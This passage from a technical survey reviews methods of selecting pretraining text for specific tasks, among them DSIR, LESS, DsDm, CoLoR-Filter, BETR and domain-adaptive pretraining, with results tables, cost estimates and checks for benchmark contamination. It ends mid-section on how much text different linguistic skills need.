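In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa, an older language model, on text selected for each of eight classification tasks, then fine-tuned it on the task. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.6 with random text, 83.5 with sources chosen by experts and 83.8 with DSIR. On ChemProt, a biomedical task about chemicals and proteins, the score was 83.1 with random text and 85.5 with DSIR, so here text from the right domain also helped with the task. Selecting text to match the worst of the eight targets for each task, instead of the task's own target, lowered the average by 6 points.

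### Estimating the effect from gradients

The direct way to measure task relevance is to train a copy of the model on one document and test it again. This takes a training step and a full test for every document, so researchers usually estimate the effect from gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text lists how fast that loss would rise as each parameter increased. A simple training step on text x subtracts x's gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate η, from the parameters. The loss on an exam question q therefore changes by about

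−η × (g_q · g_x)

where g_q and g_x are the gradients for the question and the text, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01 and a question with the gradient (1, 2). A text with the gradient (2, 1) gives a product of 4, so training on it lowers the loss on the question by about 0.04. A text with (2, −1) has no effect, and one with (−1, −1) raises the loss by 0.03.

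In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) applied this to instruction tuning, a later stage of training on instructions paired with good answers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters for four passes on a random 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, saving a copy after each pass. They used these copies to compute gradients for every example in the pool and for a handful of questions from the target task. To save memory, they trained only a small set of added parameters and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They compared gradients by cosine similarity because short answers produce larger gradients and would otherwise dominate the selection.

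This table shows accuracy after training the same model on different selections. MMLU is the set of academic questions mentioned earlier, TydiQA tests reading comprehension in nine languages, and BBH tests reasoning:

| Training examples | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% by shared words (BM25) | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% by DSIR | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
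| 5% by embedding similarity | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |

DSIR and embedding similarity did worse than random selection on all three tests. An example from TydiQA suggests why. For a reading question in Bengali, the methods based on shared words or embeddings picked Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS picked an English example that required the same skill, finding the answer in a given passage.

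Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, after which selecting data for a new task took less than a minute. At the same rate per example, a pretraining pool of 217 million pieces of text would take about 39,000 hours. LESS also needs the preliminary training on 5% of the pool it selects from, because with gradients from the original model, average accuracy was 46.2%, almost the same as with random selection. The formula treats effects as additive, so two copies of a useful example count as twice as useful. It also predicts loss, and Xia and colleagues warn that loss does not always track the accuracy of long answers.

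### Datamodels, and whether resemblance beats random data

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) defines the best selection as the subset of a given size that gives the lowest loss on the target task after training. Testing every subset is infeasible, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose even 10 documents from 100. The paper therefore approximates the best subset with a datamodel, a formula that predicts the loss from the list of documents in the training set. The formula gives each document a fixed number and adds up the numbers for the included documents. If documents A, B and C have the numbers −0.03, −0.02 and +0.01, the pair with the lowest predicted loss is A and B. Like LESS, this method assumes that a document's effect is the same whatever else is in the training set.

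Engstrom and colleagues estimated these numbers from the gradients of four 125-million-parameter models. Their pool was C4, split into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens. They compared DsDm with DSIR, a domain classifier and random selection on four target tasks, training a 125-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens in each case. DsDm improved performance on all four tasks. DSIR and the classifier did not reliably beat random selection. They failed on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and on a set of algorithm problems. They matched DsDm only on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.

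Text that helped with SQuAD often did not look like SQuAD. DSIR selected encyclopedic prose about the Greek Bible and the Soviet government, which resembles Wikipedia. DsDm's selection included an advertisement for leather sofas that asked the reader a question. Some of the text that DsDm ranked lowest also contained questions and answers, but training on the lowest-ranked text gave worse results than random text. Engstrom and colleagues compare these examples to mislabelled data.

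In a broader test, they used DsDm to select data for SQuAD, LAMBADA and a set of quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, then trained larger models and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. DSIR and the classifier selected text similar to Wikipedia, books and other text that developers consider good. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Selection | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DsDm | 1.3 billion | 38.3% |
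| Random | 1.3 billion | 36.3% |
| Domain classifier | 1.3 billion | 35.6% |
| DSIR | 1.3 billion | 35.2% |
| Random, twice the compute | 1.8 billion | 38.3% |

DSIR and the classifier did not beat random selection even when they used the same three target tasks as DsDm. About three quarters of DsDm's net gain over random selection came from three benchmarks that test reading comprehension and factual knowledge, as SQuAD and *Jeopardy!* do, so the gain was narrower than the average suggests.

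These results don't necessarily contradict those of Xie and colleagues, because the two teams tested different things. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of the task, so the selected text had to supply only vocabulary and background knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning, so the models also had to learn from pretraining how to respond to a question. Word counts are a poor measure of whether text teaches this. Selecting text that resembles the task can still work when resemblance is measured with other features. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline from ranking pages by their embedding similarity to benchmark questions.

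Whether DsDm saves compute overall depends on the size of the final model, although Engstrom and colleagues call the method relatively inexpensive. Computing gradients for all of C4 with four models of 125 million parameters would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, roughly three times as many as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Matching a model trained with twice the compute saves only one such training run. If the same advantage held for larger models, a single run would save as much compute as the scoring used at about 2.4 billion parameters, or at a smaller size if the developer reused the scores.

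### Comparing losses before and after tuning

*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates task relevance without computing gradients for each document. It trains a small model on general text, then fine-tunes a copy on text from the target task. A document's score is its loss under the general model minus its loss under the tuned one. The subtraction removes difficulty unrelated to the target task. If a page on drug doses has losses of 3.0 and 2.8, it scores 0.2. A legal notice with losses of 1.0 and 0.99 scores only 0.01, although both models predict it more easily.

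The score follows from Bayes' rule. If S is the selected text and T the target text, then

Pr(T given S) = Pr(S given T) × Pr(T) / Pr(S)

Pr(T) is the same for every selection, so the text that makes the target most probable is also the text whose own probability rises most once the target is known. This rule is exact, but the method approximates it by using two trained models instead of an average over all possible models. Like DSIR's score, the result is the logarithm of a probability ratio, but it uses language models instead of word counts. It could therefore share some of the weaknesses of scoring text by resemblance. For example, tuning a model on medical questions may make a notice about wards and nurses easier to predict, even if training on the notice doesn't help the model answer the questions.

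Brandfonbrener and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to select training data from C4 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The larger model matched one trained on 25 billion random tokens while using 25 times less data when the target was books, and 11 times less when the target was eight sets of multiple-choice questions. These figures leave out the compute used for selection. When it is included, total compute fell by a factor of 5 in their worked example for books, which kept one document in 16. The same calculation for the multiple-choice questions gives a factor of about 2.7.

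Stricter selection needs fewer training tokens but more scoring. When the developer keeps one document in 64, the two small models must process 128 tokens for every token kept, which takes almost eight times as much compute as training the large model on that token. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also score each document separately, so the method can select many documents with redundant content. They rely on removing duplicates first.

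### Correlations across existing models

Public language models differ in how well they predict a given text and how well they do on benchmarks. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) used these differences to select data without training any language models for the purpose. They measured the losses of 90 public models on pages from 9,841 websites. For each website, they calculated how consistently the models with lower loss there also scored higher on the target benchmark. They chose the websites with the strongest correlations and trained a fast classifier to recognise similar pages.

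They then compared this method with others by training models of 160 million parameters for eight tests, including four in languages other than English. The method's average rank was 1.75, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for no selection and 4.5 for DSIR. The DCLM quality classifier did slightly better, with a rank of 1.4, but only after they restricted its selection to the language of each test.

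The method assumes that a benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of a model's losses on different websites, and that training on the websites with large weights will raise the score. But larger models usually have lower loss on most text and also score higher on most benchmarks, so even useless text can show a positive correlation between low loss and benchmark score across models. In a pool that was already heavily filtered, nearly all the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.33, and selection brought no benefit. In a less filtered pool they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32, and selection helped larger models more, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The predictions were also less accurate for models trained on unusual data, such as Microsoft's Phi models.

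*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) applies the idea to single documents, using only six models from the Llama family. A document's score is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher average benchmark score also has the lower loss on that document. Six models form 15 pairs, so a document whose losses match the benchmark ranking in 12 of them scores 0.8. The researchers scored 900,000 documents and trained a classifier on the 200,000 highest-scoring and 200,000 lowest-scoring. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by this classifier averaged 33.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 31.3% for a model trained on 300 billion unselected tokens.

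The classifier takes little computation, but the scores behind it take much more. The six Llama models have at least 100 billion parameters between them, so running them over 900,000 documents of ordinary length takes roughly as much compute as training the final model on 30 billion tokens. Data selected using a mix of models from different families did not beat random data, which the researchers attribute to noise in the benchmark scores. Models within one family differ mainly in size and amount of training, so the score may identify text that stronger models predict better in general, much like *ScalingFilter*, rather than text relevant to a particular task.

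*Predictive Data Selection* also compares several methods on C4. Each model trained on 25 billion tokens, and the figures are average accuracy on eight benchmarks. The MATES method uses a small model to predict gradient-style influence and updates the predictions as training proceeds.

| Selection | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| DSIR | 42.5% | 44.6% |
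| DsDm | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| MATES | 44.0% | 45.8% |
| *Predictive Data Selection* | 44.9% | 46.8% |

DSIR again failed to beat random selection, while the methods that estimate an effect gained 0.5 to 1.3 points. The last row is less certain because the other figures come from MATES's developers and a different set of runs. Most of the last method's lead over MATES also comes from one benchmark, ARC-Easy.

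### Influence scores on code

In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection for Code Large Language Models*, Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured influence directly instead of approximating it. They pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code, then trained copies of it for a single step on each of 20,000 new files in ten languages. They recorded how the loss changed on the solutions to several sets of programming problems. The model generally did better after further training on the better half of the files than on the worse half. They did not compare the better half with random files, so the gain could come partly from avoiding harmful files.

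The scores changed as the model learned. Scores measured after 20 billion training tokens had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those measured after 100 billion, compared with 0.69 for scores measured after 80 billion. A developer who scores a pool once, early in training, may therefore be using a poor ranking by the end.

The study also separates domain relevance from task relevance within code, and in its tests the kind of problem mattered more than the programming language. On C++ problems, C++ files had the lowest mean influence of the ten languages, slightly below zero, but their scores varied the most, so they included both very helpful and very harmful files. Single training steps are noisy, and the mean was slightly negative for almost every language, so this doesn't show that a long training run on C++ would make a model worse at C++. Files' influence scores on one set of Python problems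 did little to predict their scores on another set, but their scores on the same problems in Python, Java and C++ had correlations above 0.5.

Measuring influence this way takes too much computation for a whole pretraining dataset. Xing and colleagues therefore followed MATES in training a small RoBERTa model to predict the scores from the text of each file. Even after training on 80,000 examples, its predictions correlated only weakly with the measured scores, at about 0.16. Over a full run of 100 billion tokens, files selected by these predictions gave no significant improvement over random files. MATES did beat random selection on C4, so the approach may work better on web text than on code.

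### From small models to large ones

Most of these methods are practical only if a small model can be used to select data for a larger one, and there is some evidence that it can. DsDm used models with 125 million parameters to choose useful data for a model ten times larger, and CoLoR-Filter worked when the larger model was eight times the size of the smaller one. Xu and colleagues describe another method, AttentionInfluence, in which scores from a model with 1.3 billion parameters were useful for selecting data for one with 7 billion.

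These results show that data selected by a small model can beat random data, but they don't show how much better data selected by the large model itself would be. Xia and colleagues tested this for instruction tuning. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 54.0% on the three tests with data selected by a 7-billion-parameter model, 53.1% with data it selected itself, and 51.1% with random data. Even a 14-million-parameter model that could not do the tasks selected useful data for larger models of the same family.

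Pretraining may tolerate selection errors less well, since it starts from an untrained model and lasts much longer. Even if a small model ranks documents correctly, the best share to keep can change with model size, because larger models do better with looser filters. Xu and colleagues conclude that evidence for transfer between model sizes is still limited, and the models trained on the selected data in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters.

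## What is gained and lost by selecting for a task

Before developers selected web text for particular tasks, they usually pretrained an existing model a little further on text relevant to the task. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) compared two sources of such text: a large collection from the task's domain, and the task's own training examples without their labels.

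### Further pretraining on a domain or a task

Gururangan and colleagues started with RoBERTa, which had already trained on 160 gigabytes of general English text. They chose four domains and two classification tasks in each. In domain-adaptive pretraining, RoBERTa made one pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens from the domain. In task-adaptive pretraining, it made 100 passes over the text of the task's training examples, with different words hidden each time. To check whether any extra text would help, they also tried an unrelated domain, such as computer science papers before a news task. They then fine-tuned every version on the labelled examples. These are the F1 scores, averaged over five runs:

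| Task | RoBERTa | Unrelated domain | Own domain | Task's own text | Domain, then task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 81.9 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT (medical abstracts) | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC (reasons for citations) | 63.0 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| SciERC (scientific terms) | 77.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| HyperPartisan (partisan news) | 86.6 | 76.4 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
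| AGNews (news topics) | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness (Amazon reviews) | 65.1 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| Average | 81.3 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 84.8 |

Training on text from the right domain gave better results than training on text from an unrelated one on all eight tasks, so the gain did not come simply from more training. Gururangan and colleagues also conclude that irrelevant text usually does harm. The evidence for this is weaker, because the drop in the average score comes entirely from HyperPartisan, which has only 65 test articles. On the other seven tasks, unrelated text made almost no difference on average. More than half of the estimated gain from text in the right domain also comes from a task with a small test set, ACL-ARC, which has 139 test examples.

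Training on domain text helped RoBERTa least when its original training data already covered the domain. That data included news, and more training on news articles left its AGNews score unchanged and slightly raised its loss on held-out news.

The task's own text takes far less computation. Gururangan and colleagues compared the costs on a version of RCT with only 500 labelled examples:

| Extra pretraining text | Number of texts | Size | Training steps | F1 |
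|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 79.3 |
| The 500 examples | 500 | 80 KB | 200 | 79.8 |
| The examples and similar biomedical sentences | 185,000 | 24 MB | 9,000 | 81.7 |
| Unlabelled text from the rest of the RCT dataset | 180,000 | 27 MB | 8,800 | 83.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 25 million | 47 GB | 12,500 | 82.5 |

The 27 megabytes of text from the task's own source worked better than 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers. Few developers have that much text of exactly the right kind, so Gururangan and colleagues also searched the biomedical collection for sentences similar to the examples. Selecting 50 sentences per example gave a score of 80.8, compared with 80.6 for random biomedical sentences. A larger selection scored 81.7, but they didn't compare it with a random one, so its score may partly reflect the extra biomedical text rather than the search.

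Adapting a model to one task could harm it on another in the same domain. RCT and ChemProt both use biomedical abstracts, but RoBERTa scored 80.4 on ChemProt after extra pretraining on RCT's text, compared with 81.9 without any extra pretraining.

### Training from scratch on retrieved text

In *NLP From Scratch Without Large-Scale Pretraining*, Yao, Zheng and colleagues (2022) replaced general pretraining with training on task-relevant text. They treated each labelled example as a search query and retrieved the most similar documents from a general collection with BM25, which scores documents by the words they share with the query. They then trained a new model on the retrieved documents and the labelled examples together, and finally fine-tuned it on the labelled examples alone.

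The largest task-specific models averaged 85.7 on the same eight tasks, while RoBERTa-Large, a bigger version of RoBERTa, averaged 85.5. RoBERTa-Large took 4.4 × 10^21 operations to pretrain, about 57 times the roughly 7.6 × 10^19 that each task-specific model took. For a smaller pair of models, the ratio was about 185. The amount of text fell from 160 gigabytes to an average of 3.6 gigabytes per task.

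The saving applies to a single task, because each model learns only one. Training about 57 such models would take as much compute as pretraining RoBERTa-Large once. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary pretraining may be better for someone with a thousand tasks, and that their method gives up generality for efficiency.

Most of the benefit of the extra text did not depend on its relevance. Yao and colleagues measured this on development data, which they used for choosing settings:

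| Extra text | SciERC | ChemProt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 55.1 |
| Random documents | 83.8 | 80.7 |
| Retrieved documents | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Retrieved from a collection ten times larger | 87.4 | 85.0 |

With the smaller collection, random documents provided roughly 90% of the improvement. Retrieval added two or three points, and retrieving from a larger collection added another point or more because it contained better matches. The larger collection did not help when documents were chosen at random. On AGNews, which has 115,000 labelled examples, the score rose from 93.4 without extra text to 94.5 with it, so a task with plenty of labels needs little extra text.

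Retrieved documents often had little to do with the task's subject. For example, when the query was a product review complaining of poor quality after a case broke, the search returned a passage about an algorithm's poor-quality recommendations.

### Using domain text from the start

More recent work suggests that developers should include specialised text in pretraining rather than save it all for fine-tuning. For *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the data company DatologyAI pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text. In some runs, up to 5% of the tokens came from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry text, music notation or mathematical proofs, so the model saw the collection up to 33 times. DatologyAI then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until the model's loss on held-out text from that domain stopped falling.

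Models trained on the domain text from the start reached the same final loss with 1.4 times fewer pretraining tokens for chemistry, 1.56 for proofs and 1.75 for music. They also forgot less of the general text during fine-tuning. Their losses on domain text were only 0.8% to 2.0% lower, but accuracy on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics benchmark rose by up to six points. The researchers attribute the result to reduced overfitting. During pretraining, general text surrounds the repeated domain text and makes it harder to memorise, while fine-tuning uses domain text alone.

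This method requires pretraining a model from scratch, because a developer can't add domain text to the early training of a finished public model. DatologyAI estimates that a 1-billion-parameter model with early domain text becomes cheaper than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model after processing about a trillion tokens in use. The smaller model outperformed the larger one on proofs, but on chemistry it closed only 23% of the gap between ordinary models of the two sizes.

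### Ranking web pages by benchmark questions

Models that answer questions without fine-tuning must learn many tasks from one pretraining run. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues adapted task selection to this setting with benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model converts benchmark questions, with their answers, and a sample of 10 million web pages into embeddings.
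2. Each question ranks the sampled pages by similarity, and each page's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
3. A fastText classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of the sample, then scores the whole pool, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

A page about rusting iron that ranks 50th for one chemistry question and near the bottom for every other question would score higher under BETR than a page that ranks 5,000th for all of them. With more than 14,000 questions, a page had to rank in roughly the top 200 for at least one of them to reach the top 10% overall.

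When Mizrahi and colleagues scored pages by their best match, models with about 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens averaged 62.2% on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 58.2% when they scored pages by their average rank. They also trained a classifier to tell benchmark questions directly from web pages. It was 99.5% accurate, but models trained on the pages it selected averaged only 59.7%. The BETR classifier selected better data, though it was right only about 75% of the time. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that its harder problem forces it to learn more useful features.

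The estimates of BETR's compute savings come from more than 500 models trained on 11 datasets. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on 1 to 152 billion tokens. For each dataset and benchmark, one fitted curve gave the loss on correct answers and another converted that loss into accuracy. When BETR targeted the ten benchmarks used for testing, training on unfiltered data took 4.7 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, in both RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. Training on data from the best existing filters took 1.8 times as much compute as BETR on RefinedWeb and 2.5 to 2.8 times as much on Nemotron-CC.

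The gain varied widely by benchmark. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered data ranged from 10.4 on ARC-Easy to 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in certain pages, as with school science. Most pages probably provide some practice in resolving ambiguous words, which may be why selection helped less on WinoGrande.

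On RefinedWeb, they compared BETR with the DCLM quality classifier, and also aimed BETR at 39 other benchmarks that did not overlap with the ten in the test:

| Benchmark | DCLM classifier | BETR aimed at 39 others | BETR aimed at these ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
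| Average of all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The DCLM quality classifier did not reduce the compute needed for PIQA, but targeting PIQA directly cut it by almost a factor of ten. A web crawl evidently contains plenty of text that helps with PIQA, and the classifier does not favour it. When BETR targeted the 39 other benchmarks, it discarded so much of this text that a model needed twice as much compute as with no filter (a multiplier of 0.5).

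### Domains and tasks as targets

BETR can also rank pages by their similarity to text from a domain, which allows a direct comparison of domain and task targets. The models again had about 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens, and the figures are average accuracy on the ten benchmarks:

| Target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 56.0% |
| GitHub | 52.3% |
| arXiv papers | 52.6% |
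| English Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| StackExchange | 56.3% |
| The DCLM classifier's good examples | 60.2% |
| DM Mathematics | 60.4% |
| All the domains above | 59.6% |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |

Selecting pages similar to Wikipedia worked no better than leaving the pages unfiltered, and selecting pages similar to GitHub or arXiv worked clearly worse. None of the ten benchmarks tests programming or reading research papers, so these results don't show that code and papers are poor training data in general.

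DM Mathematics consists of short mathematical questions with answers, and the DCLM examples are largely questions or instructions with responses. Their success suggests that the form of the text matters as well as its subject, though StackExchange also consists of questions and answers and hardly helped. The 39 benchmarks beat DM Mathematics by half a point, which is only about twice the variation between repeated runs. The DCLM classifier reached 61.0% at this scale, so the varied benchmarks matched a filter that its developers had improved by hand through repeated benchmark tests.

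Targeting a variety of benchmarks does seem to help once there are enough of them. When Mizrahi and colleagues increased the number of target benchmarks from one to five, accuracy on the ten held-out benchmarks stayed about the same. Accuracy then rose steadily as they increased the number of targets to 39.

### What a narrow target costs

Mizrahi and colleagues also aimed BETR at each of the ten benchmarks separately. HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a short description, and TriviaQA asks trivia questions:

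| Target | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 56.1% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% | 54.1% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| All ten | 48.9% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

Selecting data for any one of the ten benchmarks raised accuracy on that benchmark, but in half the cases the overall average was lower than with no filter. Selecting for HellaSwag halved accuracy on TriviaQA, presumably because it discarded many pages containing the necessary facts. Selecting for all ten at once gave by far the highest average, though accuracy on each benchmark was a few points lower than when selecting for that benchmark alone.

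Even ten benchmarks were a narrow target. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on the 39 other benchmarks. When the training data came from RefinedWeb, the model aimed at the standard ten averaged 44.2%, the same as with no filter, while the model trained on data chosen by the DCLM classifier averaged 46.3%. The targeted model trailed the DCLM model by 2.1 points on these benchmarks, after leading it by 1.7 on the standard ten. When the data came from Nemotron-CC, the targeted model ranked third of five on the other benchmarks, at 48.5%, behind the DCLM model at 50.4% but ahead of the unfiltered one at 45.0%.

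A later test by other researchers shows that combining targets can also go wrong. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) introduces a different measure of similarity, NAG. For each text, it records the 0.3% of neurons in each layer of an existing model that respond most strongly, and compares these with the neurons that respond to the target examples. The researchers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, a fifth of their pool. They either trained a separate model for each of six benchmarks or one model for all six:

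| Selection | Six separate models | One model for all six |
|---|---|---|
| BETR | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| NAG | 49.8% | 48.5% |

Random text gave 44.9%, so BETR's advantage disappeared when one model was trained for all six targets. Mizrahi and colleagues got a good result with ten targets, but they had ranked the pages for all ten together. In the later test, the researchers selected the best 3.3% of the pool for each benchmark separately and merged the six selections without removing duplicates. The resulting data was probably narrower, and the researchers describe this simple mixture as a lower bound.

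Similarity may also be too rough a guide for very strict selection. In the same work, keeping less of the pool for HellaSwag slightly lowered accuracy with BETR, but keeping 5% instead of 20% raised accuracy with NAG from about 60.5% to 62.3%. In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) found a similar limit with a simpler measure, the similarity between a document and the average of the target examples. This measure did about as well as their own method when they chose one document in two or four, but improved little when they chose one in 16 or more.

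Their method scores documents throughout training, using a simple formula that learns from the gradients of documents the model has just processed. This adds about 5.6% to the training compute, not counting the embeddings they compute beforehand for every document. *OPUS* (2026) also selects data during training, guided by a 30-million-token sample that it builds using best-match similarity to benchmark questions.

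### Contamination and familiar words

A filter that selects text similar to a benchmark could pick up copies of the test questions. To prevent this, Mizrahi and colleagues used only the benchmarks' training questions as targets and removed passages in RefinedWeb that overlapped with the test questions. Average accuracy was 62.3% with this removal and 62.5% without it. It was also about the same, 62.4%, when they used the test questions as targets. They did not clean Nemotron-CC this way because its rephrased text could contain test questions in different words.

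*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a similar check for a filter based only on word frequencies. The researchers kept the 20% of documents that best matched the vocabulary of seven benchmarks, and accuracy on those benchmarks rose by 4.13 points. When they removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark question, selected again and retrained, the gain was still 3.40 points.

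Copied questions therefore explain little of the improvement, but a model can still benefit from practice with a benchmark's wording. As the researchers filtered DCLM-Baseline more strictly, accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose at every step, while the average on four other benchmarks showed no trend. They also tested BETR, which raised accuracy on the target benchmarks and lowered it on the others. In most of these tests, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, so some of the gain could come from better estimates of how likely certain words are, without any broader improvement in reasoning.

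The same researchers tried their word filter on a model with 30 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other experiments. The second stage of its pretraining normally used 2 trillion tokens and raised its MMLU score from 71.2% to 75.6%. With the filter applied to the web text, 200 billion tokens raised it to 74.3%. They report no comparison with 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in tokens was due to selection.

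### Whether the gains survive post-training

Both Gururangan and colleagues and Yao and colleagues measured their gains after fine-tuning on the task, so those gains lasted through one kind of further training. It is less certain that gains would last in general-purpose models, whose developers follow pretraining with large amounts of instruction data and reinforcement learning. This later training could teach the same skills and make the choice of pretraining text matter less. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test whether it does.

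Fan and Jaggi selected pretraining data to suit the training questions of five benchmarks, and found that the advantage over random data persisted after instruction tuning. But their largest model had 720 million parameters, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of post-training matters. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Akter and colleagues in which good pretraining data gave models abilities that became visible only after post-training. A benchmark test straight after pretraining would then underestimate the value of the data. The same study found that larger fine-tuning datasets erased the benefit of good pretraining data, so the early test could also overestimate it.

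## When more unlabelled text stops helping a task

Developers who have found suitable text for a task must also decide how much of it to use. More text usually lowers a model's pretraining loss, but the model's score on a particular task can level off much earlier and sometimes falls.

### Testing whether text is redundant

Suppose a developer pretrains one model on 10 billion words and another on 100 billion, fine-tunes both on the same labelled reviews, and gets the same accuracy. The extra 90 billion words were redundant for that model, those labels and that test. A larger model, or the same model with fewer labels, might have benefited from them.

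The result also depends on how long each model trains. If the first model makes ten passes over its data, so that both process 100 billion words, the comparison isolates the value of new text. If each makes a single pass, the second model also uses ten times as much computation, so either the extra text or the extra computation could explain a higher score.

Equal scores from models trained on different amounts of text are weak evidence that more text has stopped helping, unless the test could have detected a plausible gain. If error falls in proportion to D^−0.1, where D is the amount of text, doubling the text cuts an error rate of 20% to 18.7%. With 1,000 test questions, the difference between two such models has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if their mistakes are independent, so the test would usually miss this gain. Detecting it four times out of five would take about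 14,000 questions. Fewer are enough if the models tend to get the same questions wrong, but differences between training runs add noise.

Even a real plateau can have several causes:

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too small | A tiny model has room for common phrases but not for rare medical terms | Train a larger model on the same text |
| The measure is at its ceiling | A classifier gets 96% of film reviews right, and the rest have wrong or ambiguous labels | Use a harder test |
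| Labels already supply the information | Ten million labelled emails cover almost every trick that a spam filter needs to recognise | Fine-tune with fewer labels |
| The new text is irrelevant | A model for translating English into Romanian gets another billion words of English | Add Romanian text instead |
| The new text repeats the old | The new pages are copies of news stories already in the pool | Remove copies and add text from other sources |

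Several of these can apply at once. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, if the model's limited size accounts for 0.30 nats of loss and limited data for 0.02, no amount of extra text can lower the loss by more than 0.02 nats. A larger model trained on the same text could lower it by up to 0.30 nats.

Small training runs may not reveal where a score will level off. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases they examined, and small changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a law with two constants accurately described downstream accuracy for models with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. But the ratio of tokens to parameters was fixed, so the law doesn't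 show when extra text stops helping a model of a given size.

### How much text different skills need

Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on different amounts of text. Twelve of them, three for each amount, had trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The standard RoBERTa-base had trained on about 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues used four kinds of test:

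- **Classifier probing:** They froze each model and trained a small classifier to predict linguistic features, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal activations.
- **Description length:** They estimated how many bits it would take to send someone the correct labels for those features if the recipient already had the activations. Fewer bits mean that the features are easier to extract.
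- **Grammatical judgement:** They used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model is correct if it assigns that sentence the higher probability.
- **Language understanding:** They fine-tuned the models on five tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

The curves for the first two tests were nearly flat by 100 million words. In classifier probing, 90% of the attainable improvement came within the first 20 million words, or about 10 million for syntax. The exception was a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, where scores rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

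On BLiMP, guessing gives 50%. These are the average scores for each amount of text:

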